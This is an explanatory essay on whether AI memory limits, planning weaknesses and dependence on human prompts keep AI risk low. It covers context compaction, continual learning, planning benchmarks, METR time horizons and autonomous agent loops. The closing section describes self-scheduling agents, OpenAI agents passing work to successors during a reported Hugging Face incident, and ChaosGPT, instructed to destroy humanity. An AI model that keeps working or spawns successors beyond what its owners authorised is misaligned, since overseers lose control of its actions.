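*You don't need long context* (2026) reports that leading models lost little or no accuracy on a wide range of long tasks when their context was compacted frequently. Performance on long software tasks didn't fall sharply even when the model took at most one action before starting again in a new window. Long contexts can cost up to seven times as much to run. These results are compatible with the 26% advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for recursion, because compaction can match a full window while both do worse than a method that goes back to the original text. Software also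 suits compaction unusually well, since the code stays on disk and the model can reread whatever the summary left out.

The same technique lets a model keep a record between sessions. MemGPT, a 2023 system, let the model move text between its context window and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between working memory and disk. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a current version. When the model finishes a task, it writes a few short notes that every later session starts with, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German." It also writes detailed documentation that stays on disk until a later session needs it.

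The post includes a rough calculation of how long this could last. Suppose a model has a window of a million tokens and needs half of it for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space lasts well over a year. By then the company will have released a better model, which can shorten the old notes and keep using them.

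Space is probably less of a constraint, though, than writing and using notes well. The model writing a note has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack, and the copy reading the note has to recognise when the note doesn't apply. The post cites Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that kept bringing up stored notes where they were irrelevant. It proposes training both skills directly by rewarding notes according to how well later sessions do with them, but its author had not yet tried this.

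Even good notes can interfere with each other when they are in the context window together. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested an agent built on Llama 3.1 70B on ToolQA, a set of questions that require database lookups. The agent got 96.9% right when given written advice for the kind of question at hand. It got 88.4% when the window held the advice for all six kinds of question at once, though it had lost no information. On office tasks, the same change lowered its score by about eight points. Retrieving only the relevant notes would avoid some of this, if the scaffold can identify them.

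These tools largely resolve the objection that AI systems can't remember last week. An agent can look up what happened then, though it makes errors, and it has a far larger store of records to search than any employee. It remains unclear whether an agent that uses these tools has learned anything.

### Why a note is not a skill

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the best-known case that memory limits have not been worked around in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his show by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and drafting essays with him, and he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had also started out imperfect, but they became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what worked, while the models did not improve. He called the models' lack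 of *continual learning*, or lasting improvement from experience on the job, "a huge huge problem".

Patel argues that instructions are no substitute for practice. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. He thinks people "teach" language models like this, because a model starts every session with the notes but without the practice.

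He had seen models' suggestions improve within a session after he rewrote their bad paragraphs and showed them the result, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. He doubted that summaries could preserve it. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that the two of them had worked hard for, because the reason for it was missing from the summary.

A note helps only if someone can put the lesson into words and the model later finds the note, understands it and applies it. A practised editor can sense that a clip is two seconds too long without going through any of those steps. A model also stores a note in its context window differently from what it learned in training. In his June 2026 essay, Patel calculated that Llama 3 70B holds about 35 million times as much information per token for text in its window as its weights retain per token of training data. Unlike the window,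 which keeps nearly everything, the weights can keep only what many examples have in common, and he thinks this compression is what turns experience into intuition.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, models would take over less than 25% of white-collar employment, but researchers at Anthropic had told him that even in that case white-collar jobs would be automated within five years. He estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work.

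He did not conclude that the risk was low. He thought an AI that could learn on the job might become a superintelligence quite quickly without any further invention, because its copies would work in thousands of firms at once and pool what they learned. He considered a dangerous superintelligence in 2028 plausible enough to prepare for. He was reassured that companies release things early, so he expected a poor version of continual learning to appear before a good one and give plenty of warning.

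Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with Patel about the obstacle. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people and models differ in degree in how they learn. In his view, people learn on the job mainly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does when it rewards a model for good results. Models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but both weaknesses were shrinking. Greenblatt thought that ordinary training could already handle Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had packaged it as a convenient product. He also expected AI to automate AI research before it learned from experience as efficiently as the best people do.

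*Prosaic Continual Learning* objects instead that most of what an employee learns at a firm is information, which can be put in documents. Documents seem able to convey a fact, such as a preference for German, but not a skill, such as timing a cut, and jobs differ in how much of each they require.

### Training experience into the weights

The obvious way to give a model a skill is to change its weights. Alakuijala and colleagues tried this with their hints. They used two copies of the same model. The teacher saw the task and the written advice, and the student saw the task, usually without the advice. They then adjusted the student's weights until it gave each possible next word about the same probability as the teacher did:

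$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid s) \approx \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s, h)$$

Here *s* is the task and everything done so far, *h* is the advice, and *π* gives the probability of an action *a*. After training, the student acts as if it had been given the advice.

In two further rounds, they corrected the agent's remaining mistakes. A human reviewed its failures and described each type of mistake, such as listing the same university twice. A language model then searched the records for the steps where that mistake occurred. At those steps, the teacher got a reminder ("Remember to remove duplicate institutions") and produced a better action, which the student learned to produce without the reminder.

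| System | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all advice in the window | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o, all advice in the window | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Trained Llama, round 1, no advice | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Trained Llama, round 2, no advice | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| Trained Llama, round 3, no advice | 97.9% | 90.3% |

The corrections took only 36 hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench. The trained agent was three to four times as fast as before, because it no longer had to read the hints at every step. It got no worse at standard tests of coding and arithmetic. When the researchers held back some types of ToolQA question from training, the agent scored 86.4% on them, about level with GPT-4o, so it had learned more than the particular questions it was trained on.

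The skill is stored in the weights, but this is some way from learning on the job because researchers found the mistakes and wrote the hints. They also trained a separate agent for each benchmark, and didn't test whether the ToolQA agent could still do ToolQA after being trained on office work.

That matters because of *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a network to lose old abilities when it trains on new material. In September 2026 Patel discussed it with three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to 张's Chinese report on the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill of the training company Baseten said that a model starts to lose general abilities after some hundreds of small updates for a single customer. This happens with both ordinary training on examples and teacher-and-student methods. Reinforcement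 learning changes the weights less, so it does less damage but also adds little new knowledge.

Companies do update deployed models where they have enough data. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has a model that suggests edits and learns from which ones programmers accept. It serves over 400 million requests a day, all of which train the same skill. O'Neill described a similar process for Composer, another Cursor model. The company tests a new version every five hours and keeps it only if it scores better. These systems learn what millions of users have in common, but a single firm produces too little data for them to learn how it likes its invoices.

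In June 2026 Patel hoped that self-distillation would get around this. The method resembles that of Alakuijala and colleagues, except that the teacher is given a whole working session instead of a page of advice. Nobody has to write hints or define success, and the student gets a correction for every word instead of one score at the end. O'Neill's remarks three months later suggest that it works for a while, until the model starts forgetting. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, disagrees that forgetting is a deep problem and calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has unusual expertise, but also a stake in being right, because he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

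### Patel's change of mind

Patel stayed cautious for more than a year. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he called himself moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. He pointed out that AI companies were paying to train models in one office skill after another, which would be wasted effort if a system that learned like a person were near.

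On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He thought AI that equals the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months.

The main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Patel granted that AI was much better at settling well-defined questions than at finding new ones worth asking. But he argued that AI research depends more than mathematics does on settling well-defined questions, because companies care mainly about whether a change makes a model measurably better. They can make a lot of progress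 by persistently trying known ideas and combining them across fields.

He also cited evidence that this had begun. After three months inside Anthropic, the evaluation organisation METR found that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably in large part because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

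Models still had not learned to learn on the job. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeated that the missing learning abilities hold models back, and that models are still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor", he said. But this obstacle mattered less to his forecast than it had in June 2025. He had previously assumed that AI would have to learn like an employee before it could transform the world. He now thinks it can first become very good at AI research, where results are easy to measure, and that a year of automated research will then supply the other abilities. He suggests measuring progress partly by how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, which tests much the same ability that he found missing in 2025.

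Patel's new argument has a weak point that O'Neill had already identified in September. Continual learning may need a new basic method, and today's AI may be unable to invent one, so progress could stall at systems that excel at measurable tasks but still can't edit a podcast. Patel answers that earlier breakthroughs, such as the transformer, came largely from combining existing ideas, but nobody can yet show which of them is right.

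Either way, Patel's change of mind shows that a forecast based on a missing ability can go wrong while the ability is still missing. A contributor to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had raised this point in a reply to Patel's 2025 essay. He largely agreed with Patel about the models of the day but put even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel, because he expected AI to speed up the research. Anyone who argues that this gap will keep risk low for a given period therefore needs to estimate how fast AI research will progress, and a model's inability to learn one firm's habits is poor evidence of that speed.

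## Planning and long tasks

In his debate with Brown, LeCun based his confidence mainly on the claim that language models cannot plan. He also argues that errors accumulate as a model writes, so it would fail to finish a long task even if it started with a perfect plan. In tests of both claims, models have done far better since 2023, but they still do badly at work whose results are hard to check.

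### A problem with three blocks

AI researchers have mostly studied a simplified form of planning called *classical planning*, in which nothing is hidden and every action has a known result. A problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, which are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal without breaking a precondition.

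Suppose that blocks A and B stand on a table and block C sits on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Put B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Put A on B.

The goal has two parts, and a planner that tackles them one at a time has to undo its own work. If it first puts A on B, it has to take A off again before it can put B on C. Starting with B on C leaves A buried under both. The planner has to consider how each action affects later ones, which LeCun says language models can't do.

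Three blocks can be arranged in only 13 ways, so a simple program can try them all. Ten blocks can be arranged in almost 59 million ways, and programs for larger problems need good rules of thumb about which actions to try first.

### PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2022) tests whether language models can solve such problems. Its best-known part contains 600 problems with three to five blocks. The model reads the rules and a problem and writes a plan, and a program simulates the plan to check it. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, solved about a third of the problems.

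The researchers also disguised the problems by changing the words. For example, "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The logic is the same, so this doesn't affect an ordinary planning program, but GPT-4 solved fewer than 5% of the disguised problems. The PlanBench team concluded that GPT-4 had mostly been recalling text about stacking blocks. A person would also find the disguised problems harder, but could translate them back into the original words and work on those.

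In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) repeated the test with o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The best model of the older kind had solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems and under 5% of the disguised ones. On larger problems, with six to twenty blocks and plans of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved only about 24%. When given unsolvable problems, it still wrote out a plan more than half the time.

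### Generate, check, revise

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University leads the PlanBench group. Based on the early results, he and his colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, that a language model can neither reliably produce a correct plan nor tell whether a plan is correct. They thought it was good at producing plausible guesses and proposed pairing it with an external checker.

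On the three-block problem, the loop might run like this. The model's first plan begins with "pick up A". The checker simulates the plan and finds that this step breaks a precondition, because C is on A. The scaffold adds this message to the prompt and calls the model again. The second plan moves C to the table, puts A on B and then picks up B. The checker reports that the last step fails because A is now on B. The third plan is the six-step one above. The checker finds no fault, so the loop returns it.

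With up to 15 rounds of checking, GPT-4's success rate rose to 82% on blocks problems and 70% on package-delivery problems, but only to about 10% on the disguised blocks problems. The model still has to produce a correct plan itself, even when a checker can reject the bad ones.

The checker also has to be reliable. In an earlier experiment by Kambhampati's group, GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 block-stacking problems alone, 55 when a second copy of GPT-4 checked its plans, and 88 when a dedicated checking program did. The second copy approved most of the faulty plans it was given.

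Critics often cite the first half of the position paper's title to support premise 1. But the rest of the paper describes a system that plans much better than the model inside it, and premise 1 is about the whole system. The system is still limited because someone must supply the checker. For blocks, a short program is enough. Programmers already have compilers and automated tests, and an intruder can see whether a password worked. But no program can check a plan for launching a product or reforming a school.

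Developers have since moved some of the checking into training. A reasoning model attempts many problems whose answers a program can verify, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes this as compiling the checker's signal into the model. On that view, o1's better scores fit Kambhampati's original position, but they also mean that a user no longer needs the checker for many problems.

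### GPT-5 against a planning program

LAMA is a conventional planning program that won its category at the International Planning Competition in 2008 and 2011, and researchers still use it as a baseline. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares three leading language models with LAMA on 360 problems in eight domains from a recent competition. Many of the problems are far larger than PlanBench's. The models had to write out each plan without tools or a checker.

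GPT-5 solved 205 problems and LAMA solved 204. When the researchers replaced all the meaningful names with meaningless ones, GPT-5's total fell to 152. The other two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, also did worse, though the drop was smaller than earlier studies had found.

GPT-5 still gets some help from familiar words, since it solved 152 problems rather than 205 when they were stated in meaningless symbols. But solving 152 large problems in that form clearly takes more than recalling text about blocks. LAMA still takes much less compute, and an agent can use it too if the model writes the problem in the formal language LAMA reads and the scaffold runs the program. The claim that AI systems cannot plan is therefore out of date for classical planning.

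LeCun can reply that he means planning in the physical world, where nobody supplies a complete list of actions and their effects. These benchmarks don't test that. They are closer to computer intrusion, where an agent uses commands whose effects are mostly documented, although much of the target network is hidden at the start.

### One per cent, a thousand times

LeCun's argument about errors is a short calculation. According to PPC Land, he presented it at New York University in September 2025 under the heading "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". *Auto-regressive* means that a model produces each token from those before it. If each step has a probability *e* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the probability that all *n* steps are right is

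$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If a system has a 1% chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Yann LeCun wrote on a slide that this compounding of errors was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The arithmetic is correct, but it also shows how much a small improvement is worth. A model that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 of them. If it errs on 0.1%, it has an even chance of completing 693. Better training can reduce *e*, and a scaffold can reduce it further without changing the model, for example by asking for each step three times and taking the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong, which happens with probability

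$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

For *e* = 1% this is about 0.03%.

| Attempts at each step | Error per step | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 0.004% |
| Majority of three | 0.03% | 74% |
| Majority of five | 0.001% | 99% |

Tripling the resources used therefore turns a task that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. Engineers have long used the same method to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

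Voting works this well only if the attempts fail independently. Suppose that on one step in a thousand the model misunderstands something and gives the same wrong answer every time, and that its other errors, at 0.9% of steps, are random. Its total error rate is still 1%, but a majority of three now gets through 1,000 steps only 29% of the time. More attempts can't raise this above 37%, because they all give the same wrong answer on the steps the model misunderstands. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they are likely to share some misunderstandings. Using a different model as a checker may help if its misunderstandings are different.

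Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Three copies may agree on the next chess move, but they will each write a different paragraph if asked to continue a legal brief. The scaffold then needs some way to judge which paragraph is best, and it may choose the wrong one if its method is poor.

LeCun's formula also assumes that every error is final, which matters more for agents. A mistyped command usually produces an error message, and the model can correct it on the next call. Reasoning models often correct mistakes in their own chain of thought. Errors that the agent finds and repairs take extra steps but don't ruin the task. The formula fits best where a mistake is invisible or can't be undone, as when an agent sends a payment to the wrong account. It applies equally to people, such as a clerk copying out a thousand figures, which is why offices have checking procedures.

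### Towers of Hanoi

Researchers have tested AI systems on long sequences of steps most thoroughly with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a stack of discs of different sizes stands on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. The method is simple and well known, so the difficulty is almost entirely in carrying it out.

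*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles at increasing sizes. The models did well on small puzzles, but past a certain size none of them solved any. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Many readers took the study as proof that the models' reasoning was fake.

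Alex Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote partly as a joke, with Anthropic's Claude Opus as first author. The paper contained mistakes, but it also found a serious flaw in Apple's tests. One puzzle involves ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain rules, and it has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve these versions. Lawsen also argued that the longer Hanoi puzzles tested whether a model could type out thousands of moves within its output limit. When he asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, models wrote one easily.

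Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models handled more than 100 pairs on river puzzles that had solutions, so Apple was wrong about those puzzles. Apple was partly right about the Towers of Hanoi, because models still ran into trouble at about eight discs when the researchers let them work in stages so that the output limit mattered less.

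A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly as puzzles get longer, even if its error rate per move stays the same. By LeCun's formula, a model that gets 0.27% of moves wrong has an even chance of finishing eight discs, which take 255 moves, about a 6% chance of finishing ten, and almost no chance of finishing twelve. This can't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, but a score of zero at twelve discs is compatible with a model that gets 99.7% of moves right.

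### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) treated the error formula as an engineering problem. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they had GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, solve the puzzle with twenty discs, which takes over a million moves.

Each call to the model covered a single move, the smallest step the task could be split into. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, and the model returned its move and the resulting position. No call included the rest of the history, so the prompt did not grow as the task went on, and a confused passage could not affect later ones.

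For each move, the scaffold kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these were often signs that the model had become confused, and confused answers are more likely to share the same error. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the chance of choosing the right move is at least

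$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The model got about 0.2% of single answers wrong, so without voting it would have made about 2,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. With a lead of three votes, the formula gives about a 99% chance of no mistakes, and the run finished without any.

The result shows that accumulating errors need not stop a language model from finishing a very long task. It is much weaker evidence about planning, because the researchers supplied both the division into steps and the rule for each step. Every position in the puzzle also has one best next move, which makes votes easy to count. Most long tasks don't come already divided into equal steps, and working out how to divide them is much of the work.

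### How METR measures long tasks

METR developed the most widely used measure of how well agents handle long tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's *time horizon* as the length of task the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. They get the same instructions and tools as the agents. If several people succeed, METR averages their times, using the geometric mean, which a single very slow person affects less. Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a curve to the results for each agent. As METR sets out in an account of its method from March 2026, the curve is equivalent to

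$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the agent's chance of success. The values of *h* and *β* are chosen to best match the agent's passes and fails. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The number *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

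A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a human two hours, though people often think it means the agent can work alone for that long. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a human, and an agent can also run for days without achieving anything. Nor can an agent with a two-hour horizon necessarily do everything a person does in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR's human testers also come to the tasks without background knowledge, like a new employee or a contractor, so someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

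A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. Among tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is good evidence against LeCun's assumption that errors are independent. But repeated attempts would help only with the mixed third, and voting among copies of GPT-5 wouldn't help with the tasks it always failed.

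The shape of the curve also suggests that success depends a good deal on what a task involves, as well as how long it is. If every minute of work carried an equal risk of a fatal error, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's fit gave a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over one. The agent failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than it would have with a constant error rate.

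### From one hour to a working week

METR published its first estimates in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's revised estimates and a later one for Opus 4.6, which Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, reported in March.

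| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

On the larger set of tasks, horizons had doubled every 131 days since the start of 2023, and every 89 days since the start of 2024. The original doubling time of seven months still held for the whole period from 2019, so progress seems to have sped up.

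The pace surprised people who follow it professionally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in mid-January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, when the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. She didn't take the exact number literally, because METR had too few very long tasks to measure it well, but she considered her forecast much too conservative. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

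METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that length is the top of the range Cotra had thought likely for the end of 2026.

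### How solid the trend is

The individual horizons are rough estimates. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest. It found that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. METR thinks the longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear, and that correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. A small number of tasks can change a horizon by as much. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven.

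Other corrections raise the estimates. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the failed human attempts, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but this has not been tested.

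Fithian (2026) questions whether equal multiples of human time mean equal progress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He estimated how hard the 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moved through this easy range in the two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the horizon probably overstates how much they improved in that period. This effect doesn't explain the growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily again above 30 minutes.

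For premise 3, the trend in METR's time horizons matters much more than their current level. If every horizon were twice its true value, the models would be one doubling behind where they seem to be, which is less than four months at the latest rate. A critic who expects long tasks to stay out of reach for years needs a reason to think that the trend will stop or that the horizons measure the wrong thing.

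### Tasks that need judgement

The best argument that it measures the wrong thing comes from work without a clear success criterion. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the results may take years to appear and experts may still disagree about them. Kambhampati's loop and the voting in the Hanoi experiment are limited in the same way.

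METR has begun to test such work. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, and one of the five tasks was to assess conceptual arguments. In the November update, models also had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

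AI companies' internal data also suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own employees gave to AI. He calculated that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

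Some of that difference is to be expected. Naam compares the companies' data with extrapolations, which may themselves be wrong. An employee who knows the code well may need 15 minutes for something that would take METR's contractors several hours, so the same task counts as much shorter in a company's records. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. A factor of 30 or 40 is still large, and "a working week" will badly mislead anyone who takes it to describe ordinary office work.

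The gap in judgement is therefore real, and it is a better-supported version of the old claim that models cannot plan. How long it will last is much harder to estimate. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and staff opinions don't provide a quantity whose growth can be measured, so there is not yet a trend to fit. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year could be most of the progress needed for useful research judgement or only a small part of it.

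## Running without a human prompt

An AI system that can do a week's work may still seem harmless if it does nothing until a person asks. Noah Smith argued this in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Noahpinion, 2023). He wrote that science-fiction AIs think all the time and can therefore decide to act, whereas LLMs "only fire up their processors when a human tells them to say stuff." Leaving one running would be expensive, he said, and he doubted that it would do anything except produce more text. He thought people act spontaneously because they constantly receive sights, sounds and their own thoughts, while a model gets one narrow kind of input, at times that humans choose. He accepted that engineers might change this someday, but said that nobody knew how to make an LLM autonomous.

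Smith's description fits a model on its own. The weights are a file, and nothing happens until a program runs text through them. When the calculation ends, the model isn't pursuing anything. But the calculation is the same whether a person or a timer starts it, and a text file can store a goal between calculations. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe such agents, which pursue a goal stored as readable text by calling a model repeatedly. They think these agents lower the risk, partly because the agents' behaviour is predictable.

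### The loop, the clock and the task list

In simplified form, a program that makes the human prompt unnecessary looks like this:

```
at 7:00 every day, or when an email arrives:
    window = instructions + goal + task list + latest notes
    repeat:
        action = model(window)
        if action is "done for now": stop
        result = run(action)
        add action and result to the log
        window = window + action + result
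        if the window is nearly full or the budget nearly spent:
            notes = model(window + "Write notes for your successor")
            save notes
            start a new instance and stop
```

Only the two lines containing `model(...)` use the language model. The rest is ordinary code. The actions the model can choose include changing the task list.

Suppose the owner of the small firm has written the goal "get overdue invoices paid". On 3 October the agent emails a customer, adds "invoice 114: if still unpaid on 17 October, send a second reminder" to the task list, and stops. Each morning a new instance reads the list and finds nothing to do about invoice 114. On 17 October another instance reads the list, checks the bank statement and sends the reminder. The written goal and the task list let the system pursue the goal for two weeks without the model itself keeping any goal over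 that time.

Smith's point about cost doesn't apply to this design, because a clock handles the waiting and costs almost nothing to run. His point about input is weaker here, since an email from a stranger can start the loop at a time the owner didn't choose.

Running an agent without a human prompt takes no unusual technology. Cloudflare's *Calling LLMs*, a page of instructions for software developers, explains that an agent "can call models on its own schedule without a user present." Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a programmer can build a working agent of this kind in one evening with "a bash script and a JSON file", meaning a short list of commands and a small structured text file. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which relays a report in *Wired*, says that in August 2026 OpenAI was testing a mode for its coding agent Codex that it had not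 yet released. In this mode, the agent would create its own follow-up tasks and keep working until explicitly "put to sleep".

Companies have worked hardest on making the loop survive interruptions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that writes every event to a log outside the context window and the scaffold. If the scaffold crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The log also preserves whatever a summary leaves out, so a later instance can reread the steps that led to an action. AI Engineer (2026) describes an Anthropic method for big programming jobs. A first agent turns a vague request, such as to build a copy of the office chat program Slack, into a list of features, a progress file and a setup script. The list records whether each feature passes its tests, and later sessions start from these files.

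During the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI had separately started kept a shared written record and passed work to successors, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

### AutoGPT had the loop

Most of this machinery existed when Smith was writing. According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. It soon became the top project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. When a user typed in a goal, AutoGPT used GPT-4 to split it into tasks, rank them and carry them out. It could use tools such as a web browser, track its progress in an external memory and add tasks to its own queue.

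The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *On AutoGPT* that spring that AutoGPT had accomplished "Nothing, absolutely nothing," though he conceded that some people found it useful for market research. It strayed from its tasks, got stuck in loops and left jobs half-finished, and GPT-4 could do most of what it did well without it. Mowshowitz judged AutoGPT harmless even though someone had already launched a version called ChaosGPT with instructions to destroy humanity.

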